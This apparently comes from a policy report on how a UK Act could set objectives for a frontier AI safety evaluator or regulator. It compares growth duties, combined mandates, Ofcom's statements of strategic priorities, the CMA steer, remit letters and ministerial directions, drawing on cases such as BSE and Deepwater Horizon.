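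Lord Phillips's public inquiry, which reported in October 2000, disagreed with the many people who had concluded that the ministry protected farmers at the expense of consumers. It found that the government had honestly believed the risk to people was remote and had not lied, but had been so anxious to prevent an alarmist over-reaction that it ran a mistaken campaign of reassurance. The public still felt betrayed and stopped trusting official statements about risk. The case is therefore weak evidence that a promotional role corrupts scientific judgement, but better evidence that it makes an honest mistake look like a cover-up, which an AI evaluator should worry about just as much.

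### Research on combined mandates

Governments usually split an agency after a scandal, so the famous cases are a biased sample that leaves out bodies that combined two roles without trouble. Carrigan tried to correct for this by comparing 144 US federal agencies, using the White House budget office's ratings, made between 2002 and 2008, of how well federal programmes had met their goals.

The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work scored an average of 47.9 out of 100, against 56.9 for the rest. The gap was still about 9.5 points after adjusting for each agency's funding and political leaning. This supports the common view that combined mandates do harm. But if the other work had routinely crowded out regulation, the combined agencies' regulatory programmes should have scored lower than their other programmes, and they scored slightly higher, at 49.0 against 48.2.

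The ratings are an imperfect measure. They were made under President George W. Bush, and conservative-leaning agencies scored considerably higher than liberal ones, which suggests that the examiners' politics affected the ratings. They also measure success against stated goals, so an agency that set itself easy safety targets could have done well. Governments may also give several roles to agencies whose work is already difficult.

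Carrigan found limited support for the usual explanation of the performance gap, which is that staff with several missions do not know which one matters. In surveys of federal employees, about 29% of staff in combined agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% elsewhere. When he took this into account, the performance gap shrank by only 14%. He thinks much of the rest comes from the difficulty of coordinating tasks that depend on one another, which splitting an agency can make worse.

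Carrigan's main case study is the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling in the United States, sold oil companies the leases to drill, and collected the government's revenue from oil and gas. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion of April 2010 spilled millions of barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, critics blamed this combination of roles, and the government broke the agency into three. Carrigan found little sign that revenue collection had weakened regulation. The revenue and regulatory staff had different skills and poorly connected computer systems, and the revenue operation was centred in Colorado, over a thousand miles from the Gulf. Before 1982, two separate agencies managed offshore leasing and drilling, and they duplicated work and fought over responsibilities.

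Carrigan found a better explanation in politics. Regulation was a main subject of more than 20 congressional hearings in the agency's first 13 years, but of only one in the next 15. In those 15 years Congress also passed laws to encourage drilling, including a 2006 law that required the agency to try to lease almost six million acres within a year. He thinks an agency with two conflicting aims will tend to favour whichever one is favoured by the politicians who oversee it, which could be safety.

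This is a better defence of the revenue role than of the promotional one. The staff who sold leases worked in the same offices as the staff who inspected rigs, and political pressure for more drilling took effect in those offices. A supporter of a growth objective for an AI safety body could fairly cite Carrigan to show that combined mandates need not cause failure, but he also gives a reason to expect trouble under ministers who badly want growth.

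He concludes more broadly that combining roles can be worthwhile when the underlying tasks need close coordination. By that standard, the case for combining AI testing with AI regulation is fairly good, because a regulator needs test results to make decisions. The case for combining testing with promotion is poor, since a department can run a scheme to help small firms adopt AI without knowing how evaluators probe a model for knowledge of pathogens. An exception might be helping to build a British industry of private testing firms, since that work would draw on the evaluator's expertise.

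Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argues that an agency, even one that no industry has captured, will do worst on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. The US Forest Service, for example, has to provide timber and protect wildlife. It can count the timber easily, and critics have accused it of putting timber first.

The theory supports both sides of the argument about AI. A body with safety and growth objectives could count investment announcements and models released on time, but not the attacks its work had prevented, which suggests it would neglect safety. Yet harms that do happen are highly visible, while the benefits lost through delay are not, which is the supporters' first argument. Much would depend on what the body had to put in its annual report. If Parliament did include growth, it could at least require the body to publish measures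 of safety that do not depend on a disaster happening, such as how many serious weaknesses developers had fixed and how long the fixes took.

Biber also describes ways to protect a neglected goal without giving it to the same agency. A second agency can act as a "lobbyist" and comment on the first one's decisions, or as a "regulator" with power to block them. The lobbyist role is gentler and cheaper and causes less delay and litigation, but it is less effective. In the UK, the business department could take that role by submitting a published opinion on the economic effects of any proposed restriction on a model. The department would then make the case for growth, and the safety body would not have to argue both sides.

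Neither study examined the wording of a British statute. Carrigan compared agencies with different functions, which are not the same as objectives. Unlike the Minerals Management Service, an evaluator with a secondary growth objective would not be selling anything to the companies it tested, so the harm might be smaller than his figures suggest.

### Secondary objectives and softer duties

Ranking an agency's aims is the main alternative to splitting them up. Carrigan and Poole (2015) discuss both remedies and their limits. The best-known British ranking is in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which gave the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority a secondary objective to facilitate the international competitiveness of the UK economy, particularly financial services, and its growth in the medium to long term. They must do this subject to aligning with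 relevant international standards.

The objective's effect is hard to isolate. The two regulators abolished the cap on bankers' bonuses in October 2023, two months after the objective took effect, but they had proposed the change in December 2022, before Parliament passed the Act, and a chancellor had announced the policy before that. The objective also did not stop ministers from intervening. In 2025 Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, tried to arrange a meeting between banking regulators and Revolut, a financial technology company seeking a full UK banking licence. According to City AM, the Governor of the Bank of England reportedly blocked it because he was concerned about political interference. The regulators seem to have been able to refuse more because they were independent than because of how their objectives were ranked.

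International standards for bank capital limit how far a national regulator can loosen its rules to attract business, but frontier AI has no equally settled standards. An AI regulator given the same competitiveness objective might therefore feel pressure to match the lightest rules abroad, and the condition about international standards would do little to stop it. Growth alone would be a safer aim than competitiveness, because a regulator can promote it without comparing Britain's rules with other countries'.

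The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses a softer form. It replaces the Information Commissioner with an Information Commission, whose principal objective is to secure an appropriate level of protection for personal data and promote public trust in its use. The regulator must also have regard to other matters where they seem relevant, including the desirability of promoting innovation and competition, the prevention of crime and the protection of children. The duty is new, so there is little evidence of its effect yet.

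In an AI Act, the reference to trust would suit an evaluator badly, because an evaluator that finds a serious weakness in a model ought to reduce public trust in it. The BSE crisis showed what can happen when officials try to protect public confidence. Drafters could instead tell the body to give the public accurate information about risk, and let people decide how much to trust AI.

Parliament gave the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious science, a broad economic duty in 2022. The agency must have regard to the desirability of benefiting the UK through economic growth or another economic benefit, scientific innovation, or a better quality of life. Because these are alternatives, a project can qualify by improving lives even if it never makes money. The same Act lets the agency give particular weight to the potential benefits of research that carries a high risk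 of failure. Accepting that risk is sensible for a funder, which loses only its grant when a project fails. The agency's early programmes include one on mathematical guarantees of safety for AI systems, so the duty has not kept it from funding safety research. But the agency opened only in 2023, and basic research takes much longer than that to produce economic returns.

If a frontier AI body also awarded research grants, Parliament could apply this duty to the grants alone. Carrigan's figures are mildly encouraging, since agencies that combined research and development with other work scored no worse than the rest.

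Roche and colleagues, writing for the campaign groups the Fairness Foundation and Unchecked, want to replace the existing growth duty with a "Fair Growth Duty". Under it, regulators would consider the social and environmental consequences of their decisions alongside the economic ones. They would report every year and have to show that the duty had not undermined wider social and environmental aims. They would also need checks to ensure that business involvement did not compromise their independence.

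The criticism that the existing duty is short-term and narrow is partly out of date, because the 2024 guidance defines growth over the medium to long term and counts environmental sustainability among its causes. For an AI body, a fair growth duty would also raise questions that testers are poorly placed to answer, such as whether the profits from a model go mainly to its owners or whether it replaces low-paid workers. A regulator might reasonably consider these questions, but an evaluator would need economists to answer them properly. The reporting requirement is the part most worth copying, since it would require a body with a growth aim to show each year that safety had not suffered.

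### Innovation is not growth

Growth and innovation can conflict as aims for frontier AI, though politicians often use the words interchangeably. Growth is a rise in what the economy produces. Innovation is the creation of new products and methods, and much of it never raises output. A law firm that starts using a two-year-old model may contribute to growth without inventing anything. Training a more capable model is innovation even if nobody in Britain uses it.

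An innovation objective would be riskier than a growth objective for a body that tests frontier models. A new model's abilities are both the innovation and the source of the danger, so an innovation objective would come close to requiring the body to promote what it is supposed to examine. A body with a growth objective could still defend a warning because attacks damage the economy, but it would be harder to defend the same warning as a way to promote innovation.

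Drafters can avoid much of the difficulty by specifying which innovation they mean. A duty to promote innovation in safeguards and testing methods would fit either kind of body, and AISI already does such research. A regulator could also be asked to promote competition. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, propose a single US agency that would both enforce rules on safety testing and encourage market competition. This agency would not be promoting the leading developers, since competition usually hurts them, but its two duties could still conflict, because safety tests that a large company can easily afford may keep a small rival out of the market.

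### An evaluator and a regulator that can delay a release

Suppose a regulator can hold back a new model for three months while the developer fixes a weakness. Hospitals are waiting for a diagnostic tool built on the model, and a delay might leave some cancers undetected. If the regulator's only statutory objective were to minimise the risk from AI models, it could justify almost any delay that reduced that risk slightly. A regulator with this power therefore needs an instruction to consider what the public loses when it holds back a model.

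That instruction need not mention growth. If the Act defined safety as protecting people from serious harm, the regulator could count the undetected cancers as a harm to safety. For purely financial losses, Parliament could require the regulator to choose the least costly restriction that gives adequate protection, and to publish its estimate of the cost. This would address the supporters' complaint that regulators ignore costs, without asking the regulator to promote AI. A growth objective would add something only if Parliament wanted the regulator to look for opportunities to expand the industry, or to accept some extra danger in return for prosperity. In the second case, it would be more honest for Parliament to state how much extra danger the regulator should accept.

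An evaluator has much less need of such an instruction, but its tests do take up developers' staff and computing time, and a developer that has agreed to wait for the results loses money if they are late. A duty to test promptly and avoid unnecessary burdens would address this. This duty would affect how the evaluator worked but give it no reason to prefer one result to another.

The hardest case is a single body that does both jobs, because its enforcement staff would need to weigh the economic cost of a restriction, while its testers should not. Congress faced a comparable problem in 2010, when critics said the US Federal Reserve had neglected bank supervision in favour of monetary policy. Congress left both jobs with the Federal Reserve but created a vice chair to lead supervision. A British Act could similarly give the testers their own statutory head, apply any economic duty only to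 the enforcement side, and require the body to publish test findings separately from its release decision. Outsiders could then see whether a model the testers thought dangerous had been released for economic reasons.

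## Ofcom's statement of strategic priorities

Parliament normally has to pass another Act to change a body's objectives, but ministers can use a statement of strategic priorities to influence how the body pursues them. Ofcom works under two such statements. One covers telecoms, the radio spectrum and postal services, under sections 2A to 2C of the Communications Act 2003, which Parliament added in 2017. The other covers online safety, under sections 92, 172 and 173 of the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social media and search companies to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. The two schemes have almost the same wording.

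### How ministers make and change a statement

The Secretary of State drafts the statement, which sets out the government's strategic priorities and may include particular outcomes it wants. Under both the *Communications Act 2003* and the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the minister must consult Ofcom and anyone else the minister thinks appropriate, and must give Ofcom at least 40 days to respond. The minister then decides what changes are necessary, and Ofcom cannot insist on the removal of a passage it objects to.

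The minister next lays the draft before Parliament and waits 40 days, not counting long adjournments or the gaps between sessions. If either House votes against the draft in that time, the minister cannot designate it (formally bring it into effect). Neither House has to vote in favour. Members cannot amend the draft, so they would have to reject the whole statement to remove one priority. Parliament has more control over guidance on the growth duty, which both Houses must approve.

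Once the minister has designated the statement, Ofcom must have regard to it, so Ofcom needs good reasons to depart from it. Ofcom has 40 days, or longer if the minister allows, to publish a written explanation of what it proposes to do "in consequence of the statement". It must also publish a yearly review of what it has done. Neither Act expressly requires Ofcom to list the priorities it has decided not to follow, or to explain why.

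The minister cannot amend the statement for five years unless there has been a general election or a significant change in government policy on the subject, or the minister considers that the statement conflicts with Ofcom's general duties. It is not enough for Ofcom to believe there is a conflict. In practice, an election will usually free the minister to amend the statement before the period runs out, because a Parliament lasts at most five years. The government can also make an earlier amendment possible by significantly changing its policy, although it must then repeat the whole procedure.

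| Step | Rule | Online safety | Telecoms, spectrum and post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | At least 40 days for Ofcom | 20 November 2024 to 10 January 2025 | 21 July to 18 September 2025 |
| Draft laid before Parliament | Either House can reject it within 40 days | 8 May 2025 | 11 February 2026 |
| Designation | After the 40 days | 2 July 2025 | 27 April 2026 |
| Ofcom's written reply | Within 40 days | 25 July 2025 | 4 June 2026 |
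| Next amendment | After five years, unless an exception applies | July 2030 | April 2031 |

The two waiting periods add up to 80 days, but ministers took more than seven months from opening the consultation to designating the online safety statement, and more than nine months for the telecoms statement.

### The online safety statement of 2025

In a written statement to Parliament on 2 July 2025, Kyle (2025) announced that he had designated the first statement on online safety. The version he had laid in May, the UK government's *Draft Statement of Strategic Priorities for Online Safety* (2025), contains five priorities:

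- safety by design, which means that companies should prevent harm when they design a service instead of relying on users to avoid it
- transparency and accountability of online platforms
- agile regulation that keeps up with new harms, including AI-generated content
- an inclusive society whose members can cope with harms such as disinformation
- innovation in safety technology.

Ministers invited only 38 organisations to comment on the draft statement and received 21 replies, from civil society and industry, according to the UK government's *Government response to draft Statement of Strategic Priorities for online safety* (2025).

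Ministers then made modest changes to the statement. They added that they did not want Ofcom to neglect work that the statement left out. They deleted a reference to "proportionate" safety by design after some respondents asked what it meant, though the Communications Act still requires Ofcom to have regard to proportionality. They extended a passage about terrorism content to cover child sexual abuse material, and a priority on the treatment of bereaved parents to include carers. They clarified that Ofcom should concentrate on high-risk services and leave low-risk ones freer to innovate. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child sexual abuse images online, was pleased that ministers had adopted some of its recommendations (IWF (2025)).

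Ministers rejected several suggestions that would have made the statement more prescriptive. One organisation wanted it to emphasise that Ofcom should use a particular section of the Act against child abuse and terrorism content. Ministers replied that it was "not appropriate" to use the statement to direct Ofcom to use specific powers. Others wanted more detail on what Ofcom's yearly reviews should contain, including milestones and metrics. Ministers declined because Ofcom is independent and the Act does not specify the form of the reviews. They also refused to use the statement to ask for anything beyond Ofcom's existing online safety functions, because the Act confines the statement to those functions.

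Ofcom sent its written response on 25 July 2025, according to Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom marches on with OSA while calls for more grow louder* (2025). MLex's *UK online platforms get Ofcom's response to government safety priorities* (2025) reports that Ofcom confirmed its work was aligned with the government's priorities and identified subjects that needed more discussion, such as the risks from emerging technologies.

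The Online Safety Act Network, which works with more than 70 civil society organisations, campaigners and academics, criticised the letter. Its *Response to Ofcom Plan of Work 2026/7* described the letter as at best "a fairly thin collation" of things Ofcom was already doing. Under safety by design, Ofcom offered a recently created network for research on children and promised to improve its data collection. The Online Safety Act Network found no new commitments on transparency and no ideas for dealing with AI-generated content.

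No Ofcom decision on online safety can be confidently traced to the statement. The statement may have prompted the research network, since ministers had asked for better evidence on children's experiences. But Ofcom had already set up the network when it replied to the statement, and might have done so anyway.

### The telecoms statement of 2026

Ministers made the first telecoms statement in 2019 and did not replace it for almost seven years, as the trade body techUK noted in *DSIT publishes Statement of Strategic Priorities for telecoms and spectrum* (2026). The five-year rule limits how soon ministers may revise a statement but does not require them to revise it.

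The replacement, the UK government's *Statement of Strategic Priorities for telecommunications, the management of radio spectrum* (2026), presents all five priorities as ways to support growth. They concern fixed and mobile networks, the retail market, spectrum, network security and the postal service. The statement is much more detailed than the online safety one. Ministers wanted Ofcom to report every six months on how many people take up faster broadband. They also wanted it to stop Openreach, the BT subsidiary that owns the national network of ducts and poles, from offering commercial terms that would damage competition while rivals were still establishing themselves. Both statutes allow "strategic priorities", a phrase ministers have evidently read as covering anything from a broad aim to the treatment of a named company.

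Ofcom's chief executive replied the day before the deadline in *Letter to Government on the Statement of Strategic Priorities for telecommunications* (Dawes, 2026), which mostly described work that Ofcom had finished or already planned. She also wrote that Ofcom would support the statement while continuing to give priority to its main duty to citizens and consumers. This was a polite reminder that ministers cannot use a statement to reorder the duties in the Act, even when they call growth the government's "primary objective".

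If the statement influenced any decision, it was most likely one about mobile coverage. Ministers asked for specific data on roads and railways, and Dawes promised to set out more plans for such reporting by the end of 2026, though her word "more" suggests that the work had already begun. Ministers also asked Ofcom to report on standalone 5G, which does not depend on older 4G equipment. Ofcom had first done so in 2025, before the statement took effect. It may have acted early on what it knew ministers wanted, or they may have asked for something it was already doing.

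Ofcom made a much bigger decision before the statement had legal force. In March 2026 it published its Telecoms Access Review, which sets the framework for competition between fixed networks for the next five years. The review kept rivals' cost-based access to Openreach's ducts and poles and restricted offers that could undermine competition, much as ministers wanted. But ministers did not designate the statement until 27 April, so in March Ofcom's duty was to have regard to the 2019 version. Ofcom had known ministers' current views since the previous summer's consultation and may have been influenced by them, but it had no duty under section 2B to consider them.

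### Too much influence, or too little

One objection to these statements is that they let ministers shape the decisions of a regulator that Parliament made independent. The passage on Openreach makes this a reasonable worry, since a company discussed in this way might wonder whether Ofcom or the minister was setting its terms. When Parliament debated the Online Safety Bill, however, critics of ministerial power focused on a separate power to direct changes to Ofcom's codes of practice. Neither House rejected either of the latest statements.

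Defenders of these statements can reply that ministers will try to influence a regulator anyway, and that a statement makes them do it in public. Ministers must consult, give Parliament a chance to object and stay within the regulator's existing functions, and the regulator can depart from what they ask if it has good reasons. The Lords committee's report on regulation and growth showed that some parliamentarians want more guidance from ministers.

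These safeguards vary in strength. The requirement to publish is valuable because it lets anyone compare what ministers asked for with what Ofcom did. The parliamentary veto is weaker, since a government with a Commons majority can expect to win there, and peers are usually reluctant to block government policy over one paragraph. Ofcom is legally free to depart from the statement, but its chief executive may not want to do so often because ministers appoint most of its board.

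The opposite objection is that a statement is too weak to matter. When Ofcom published its draft plan of work for 2026/27, the Online Safety Act Network found 17 mentions of growth but none of safety by design, the minister's first priority. The network said that parliamentarians who had helped develop the online safety regime shared its concern that Ofcom's teams did not understand safety by design. At an event in January, Ofcom's leaders replied that the statement informed all their work and that the plan was not meant to cover everything. They referred critics to a progress report from December 2025, in which the network found no reference to the statement.

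Counting words is a crude test, because the plan also covers broadband and post, where growth naturally comes up, and a regulator can follow a priority without naming it. Ofcom had also been consulted on the draft statement, so it is less surprising that the final version fitted its existing work. But if Ofcom says the statement informs everything it does and cannot point to anything the statement changed, outsiders cannot check the claim. The network wanted the plan to identify the new work Ofcom was doing because of the statement, to give the yearly review a basis for measuring progress.

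The statement itself is partly at fault. Ministers listed five broad priorities and then told Ofcom to carry on with all its other work as planned. A regulator with limited staff has to give some subjects less attention to give others more, so a list of priorities that allows it to drop nothing will not change much. Ministers could have made the statement stronger, without making it binding, by naming some work that Ofcom could postpone.

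### What a statement for an AI body could cover

If Parliament gave a frontier AI evaluator a safety objective and let ministers issue a statement of strategic priorities like Ofcom's, the statement would be most useful for guiding how the body divides its effort, for instance between different dangers or between testing and research. These choices depend partly on political judgement, and ministers could state their preferences without telling the testers how to run a test.

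If the body were a regulator, ministers could also use the statement to indicate how much risk they would accept in exchange for earlier access to new models. Their guidance on growth leaves this vague. They would find it uncomfortable to put in writing, but it would be worse to leave the regulator to guess.

Ministers should not be able to use the statement to influence a particular evaluation, the wording of a finding or the date of its publication. They showed restraint in the online safety statement, but the telecoms statement demonstrates that the word "strategic" does not guarantee it. Because there are so few frontier developers, even a general priority on "companies making large investments in Britain" might describe only one or two of them. An Act could prohibit any priority that concerned a particular developer or model, named or not.

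A statement could also bring growth into the work of a body whose Act did not mention it. Ofcom already has to consider investment and innovation, so ministers could build a telecoms statement around growth and stay close to the Act. If they did the same for an AI safety body, a court might decide that they had used their power for a purpose outside the Act, as a court did when a minister used pensions guidance to enforce foreign policy. The outcome would be uncertain, because the duty to have regard to the statement would itself be part of the Act. Parliament could avoid the argument by requiring every priority to serve the body's objectives. It could also let the body publish its opinion when it thinks a priority does not serve them, and require the minister to answer. Under Ofcom's scheme, only the minister's opinion about a conflict counts.

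### How often to revise it

The five-year rule suits telecoms better than frontier AI. A company laying fibre spends money for years before it earns it back, and it will invest less if ministers keep changing what they want from the regulator. In the 2026 statement, for example, ministers want gigabit broadband to reach 99% of premises by 2032. An AI evaluator has no investors of that kind. The rule would still give it some protection, because a minister who disliked its findings could not quickly redirect its work. It also needs some stability to recruit specialists and build tests.

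If Kyle had issued his February 2025 instructions to AISI as a statutory statement, they would have been fixed until February 2030 unless an exception applied. By September 2026, after the incidents with AI agents that Narayan described to the Commons, ministers might well have wanted more emphasis on loss of control. A new technical danger is not one of the exceptions, so they would first have had to change government policy significantly. The change of Prime Minister in July would not have allowed them to revise the statement either, because there had been no general election.

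The procedure would then have taken months. Open-weight models catch up so quickly that a cyber capability that only a few companies could offer when the consultation opened might be free to download by the time the minister designated the statement.

A body could work on other subjects while it waited for a revised statement, because a duty to have regard to certain priorities does not prevent work on others. AISI's study of loss of control would have been lawful throughout if its Act covered the subject. The harm from an outdated statement would be slower and less obvious, as managers found it harder to justify moving staff away from a published priority.

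Ofcom's experience suggests that ministers will not wait for a formal revision. Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, wrote to Ofcom less than four months after he designated the online safety statement, saying that it was imperative to implement the whole Act as quickly as possible (Kendall (2025), in *Implementation and enforcement of the Online Safety Act*). In June 2026 she announced new restrictions on children's use of social media and asked Ofcom to prioritise them. Ofcom's chief executive agreed the same day (Dawes (2026), in *Letter from Dame Melanie Dawes to Secretary of State for DSIT*). That month ministers also agreed yearly growth goals with Ofcom in six areas (UK government (2026), in *Ofcom growth goals*). One was broadcasting, which section 2A does not list among the subjects of a telecoms statement. None of these steps required Parliament's 40-day procedure.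 If an AI statement is too hard to update, ministers will probably use faster methods that get less scrutiny.

Ministers had a better idea in the online safety statement, where they asked Ofcom to discuss with the science department every April whether changes in AI justified a new version of Ofcom's published approach to AI. The government's priorities stay the same while the regulator updates the technical document. Similarly, ministers could set general priorities for a frontier AI body once in each Parliament, such as preventing AI from helping people to cause mass casualties, and the body could publish a testing programme that applied them to current models. Yearly updates would often come too late for frontier AI, so every six months seems more realistic.

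This would work only if ministers kept the priorities general. A statement that ranked particular abilities or named current techniques would soon be out of date, however often the body revised its programme. But a priority such as "make AI safe" would be too general to guide anyone. One test is whether a priority would lead the body to turn down work it might otherwise do.

Some developments would still require a new priority. The Act could let the body ask for one when its tests revealed a serious danger that the statement did not cover, and require the minister to answer publicly within 40 days. For urgent cases, Parliament could use a procedure it already allows for some emergency regulations, under which a change takes effect immediately but lapses unless both Houses approve it within a set time. That would be faster than Ofcom's scheme and would give Parliament a stronger say. Ministers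 might call ordinary changes urgent, so the Act could let them use the fast route to add a danger but not to remove one.

### Replying when part of the answer is secret

Ofcom publishes its replies, and it can usually do so safely even when they touch on security. In her letter on telecoms, Dawes described Ofcom's work with the National Cyber Security Centre, its closer supervision of companies' security and an investigation into network outages, without revealing any weakness that an attacker could use. An AI evaluator would have to withhold more, because a full account of how it planned to test for biological weapons might show an attacker which steps were hardest.

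The body could still publish, for each priority, roughly how much staff time it had committed, how many models it had tested, how many serious weaknesses it had reported to developers and how many they had fixed. With so few developers, these numbers might identify a company, so the body might sometimes have to combine them or delay publishing them until a weakness had been fixed. It could put the methods, detailed results and any intelligence in a classified annex, and say in public which priorities the annex concerned.

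Someone outside the government should read that annex. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee is the obvious choice, though the Act might have to extend its remit to cover the AI body. The committee could then confirm in public that the published summary was fair.

If the body decided not to follow a priority, it should have to say so publicly, even if it had to keep the reasons secret. Otherwise nobody outside government could tell whether it had used its independence or given way to ministers. This would go further than Ofcom's scheme, which requires the regulator to explain only what it proposes to do.

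Ministers might also want to issue secret priorities, such as studying models from a particular foreign laboratory. They cannot do this with an Ofcom statement, because they must publish it and lay the draft before both Houses. If an AI Act allowed a classified annex to the statement as well as to the reply, neither House could meaningfully veto the priorities in it. Parliament could require ministers to show the annex to the Intelligence and Security Committee before it took effect, and the body to disclose that the annex existed.

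## Directions, steers and informal pressure: the range of ministerial control

The statements of strategic priorities that ministers issue for Ofcom, which it must have regard to, fall in the middle of the range of controls that ministers have over public bodies. A direction, which the body must obey, is stronger in law, and a private conversation or a steer with no statutory basis is weaker. But legal strength is a poor guide to practical effect. A chair whose term is about to end may care more about a phone call from the minister who could reappoint her than about a duty to have regard to a statement of priorities.

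### Persuasion

A minister needs no legal power to phone a regulator or invite its chief executive to a meeting. Reeves's reported attempt to bring banking regulators and Revolut together was this kind of persuasion.

Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, tried persuasion on a larger scale on Christmas Eve 2024, when he wrote to 17 regulators asking each to propose five measurable things it could do within a year to promote growth. According to the law firm Bates Wells, their enthusiasm varied. The Financial Conduct Authority mentioned deep reforms and taking greater risks, while Ofcom continued to emphasise consumer protection. Some, such as the Environment Agency, replied that Parliament would have to change the law first. In March 2025 Downing Street summoned eight regulators to discuss growth.

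The Treasury's action plan that month named key regulators that were to deliver 60 pledges within a year. The National Audit Office found that about half the pledges were public or in place before the plan came out. Some of those may have been responses to Starmer's letter, but others were probably existing work that had been relabelled. Ministers also arranged to review each regulator's performance themselves.

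The law places one limit on persuasion. When Parliament gives a decision to a particular body, that body may not let someone else make it. In *H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the High Court quashed the housing minister's refusal to let a company dig gravel on farmland, because his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection. A regulator that simply did what a minister asked would be open to the same challenge. But the challenger would need evidence, and there would be little if the minister had asked by phone.

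### The steer to the competition authority

In January 2025 ministers forced out Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which investigates mergers and anti-competitive conduct and protects consumers. His interim replacement was Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. Three weeks later, ministers published a draft steer telling the CMA how to support growth. A&O Shearman's *Strategic steer and CMA policy proposals* (2025) notes that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, unusually gave a speech to accompany it.

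The UK government published the final version, *Strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority* (2025), on 15 May. When the CMA chooses which investigations to open or how to remedy a problem, ministers want it to give "appropriate consideration" to options that favour growth and investment. They also want it to consider whether a foreign agency's action already deals with the problem. In a similar steer, ministers might ask an AI evaluator to check, before testing a model, whether American agencies had already tested it.

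A&O Shearman called the steer "statutory", but ministers' text does not cite any power to issue it. Greenberg Traurig's *UK Government's 2025 Strategic Priorities for the CMA* describes it as non-binding and dates such statements to the CMA's creation in 2014. A court could enforce Ofcom's duty to have regard to its statement, whereas the government only expects the CMA to have regard to the steer. Ministers consulted on the draft, but neither House of Parliament could veto it, and ministers could replace the steer at any time.

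The steer includes some of the restraints that a statute might impose. It requires the CMA to exercise its functions independently. It also names no company, which fits what Freshfields' *The UK Government's Strategic Steer to the CMA* calls a settled practice of staying out of specific cases. Ministers also promised to respond to the CMA's recommendations on markets within 90 days, and to accept them unless there were compelling policy reasons not to. Such a promise might matter more to an AI evaluator than to a regulator, because an evaluator can only report what it finds.

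The CMA must explain in its annual report how it has applied the steer. Ministers imposed this requirement through the CMA's framework agreement, an administrative document that a public body agrees with its department. The growth duty does not apply to the CMA, but the steer brought growth into its work without an order or a vote. The Regulating for Growth Bill would give such steers a statutory basis.

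### Remit letters to the financial regulators

The Treasury's remit letters to the financial regulators have a basis in statute, and their force depends on who receives them. The strongest goes to the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the committee's first objective is to maintain price stability, and the Treasury must specify what that means at least once a year. For more than two decades it has set an inflation target of 2%. The committee must aim for that target, but it alone decides what interest rate will achieve it.

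The Treasury also writes every year to the Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system as a whole. The letter may include recommendations, and for each one the committee must say what it will do or, unlike Ofcom, why it will not act. The Treasury makes recommendations to the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority less often, at least once in each Parliament, about the economic policies they should have regard to. In November 2024 Reeves used the letters to both regulators and the Financial Policy Committee to emphasise growth.

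An annual letter suits a fast-moving subject better than Ofcom's five-year statement. The inflation letter would be hard to copy for frontier AI, however, because it gives the committee a number that everyone can check. A minister could tell an AI body to keep the danger from frontier models low, but no published index would show whether it had succeeded. The Financial Policy Committee's letter is a closer model, since financial stability is also hard to measure.

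### General directions

Section 12 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 lets the minister give the Health and Safety Executive "such directions as he thinks fit with respect to its functions". Section 92 of the Energy Act 2013 gives ministers a similar power over the ONR, the nuclear regulator. According to that Act's explanatory notes, a minister might use the power to make the ONR review the conditions in nuclear site licences, or investigate how well security works at nuclear sites.

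Ministers can also modify both bodies' functions by direction. They generally cannot add functions, but both Acts let them restore a function that an earlier direction removed, which implies that they can remove functions. If an AI body's Act copied this wording, a minister could stop the body from studying loss of control without asking Parliament. The body's main defence would be to argue that the direction defeated the purpose of the Act, as the farmers did in the milk case.

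Some directions require a body only to consider the government's policy. Gavin Williamson, then education secretary, gave one to Ofqual, England's exams regulator, in March 2020, after cancelling that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual had to have regard to his policy that, as far as possible, the spread of grades should resemble that of earlier years. In August its statistical model lowered about 39% of teachers' recommended A-level grades, and ministers abandoned the results within days. Williamson said Ofqual had assured him that the model was sound, while Ofqual's chair told MPs that its first advice had been to hold exams with social distancing. The direction had been published, so anyone could read what Williamson had asked for, which settled part of the argument.

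### Directions in individual cases

Ministers sometimes give directions about a single site, company or project. In February 2026 they directed the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which cleans up old nuclear sites, to take responsibility for the Hunterston B power station in Scotland. UK Parliament's *Direction to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority in respect of the Hunterston B* (2026) records that UK ministers acted jointly with Scottish ministers, had the consent of the site's owner, EDF, and laid the direction before Parliament. Directions are the normal way to give the authority a site, and ministers were not overruling anyone's judgement.

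A direction to a regulator about an individual case is more controversial. The Health and Safety at Work Act forbids ministers to give directions about enforcement "in any particular case", even when they act for "the safety of the State". Ministers could not, for example, order the Health and Safety Executive to drop a prosecution.

The Energy Act has a wider prohibition with an exception. Ministers may not direct how the ONR exercises any regulatory function in a particular case unless exceptional circumstances relating to national security justify it, and even then the direction must serve nuclear security. According to the explanatory notes, ministers should not overrule the ONR's expertise, but the government may know something about security that the ONR does not. A similar exception could sometimes be justified for AI. For example, a minister might need to stop a test the same day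 if intelligence showed that a foreign state was about to steal the model through the evaluator's computers.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has less protection in individual cases. Under section 5 of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022, a minister may direct it whenever the minister considers this "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security". According to the Act's explanatory notes, a direction can concern a particular case, such as ending a partnership. The power is narrow for a funder of basic research, because most of its projects have little to do with national security, but it would be broad for a frontier AI body, whose work on weapons and cyberattacks concerns national security almost every day. Judges would seldom question the minister's opinion.

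### Control over a regulator's codes

Ministerial control over a regulator's codes can affect far more companies than a direction about one case. Ofcom writes codes of practice that describe how social media and search companies can meet their duties under the Online Safety Act. It must submit each draft to the minister, who either lays it before Parliament or uses section 44 of the Act to direct Ofcom to change it.

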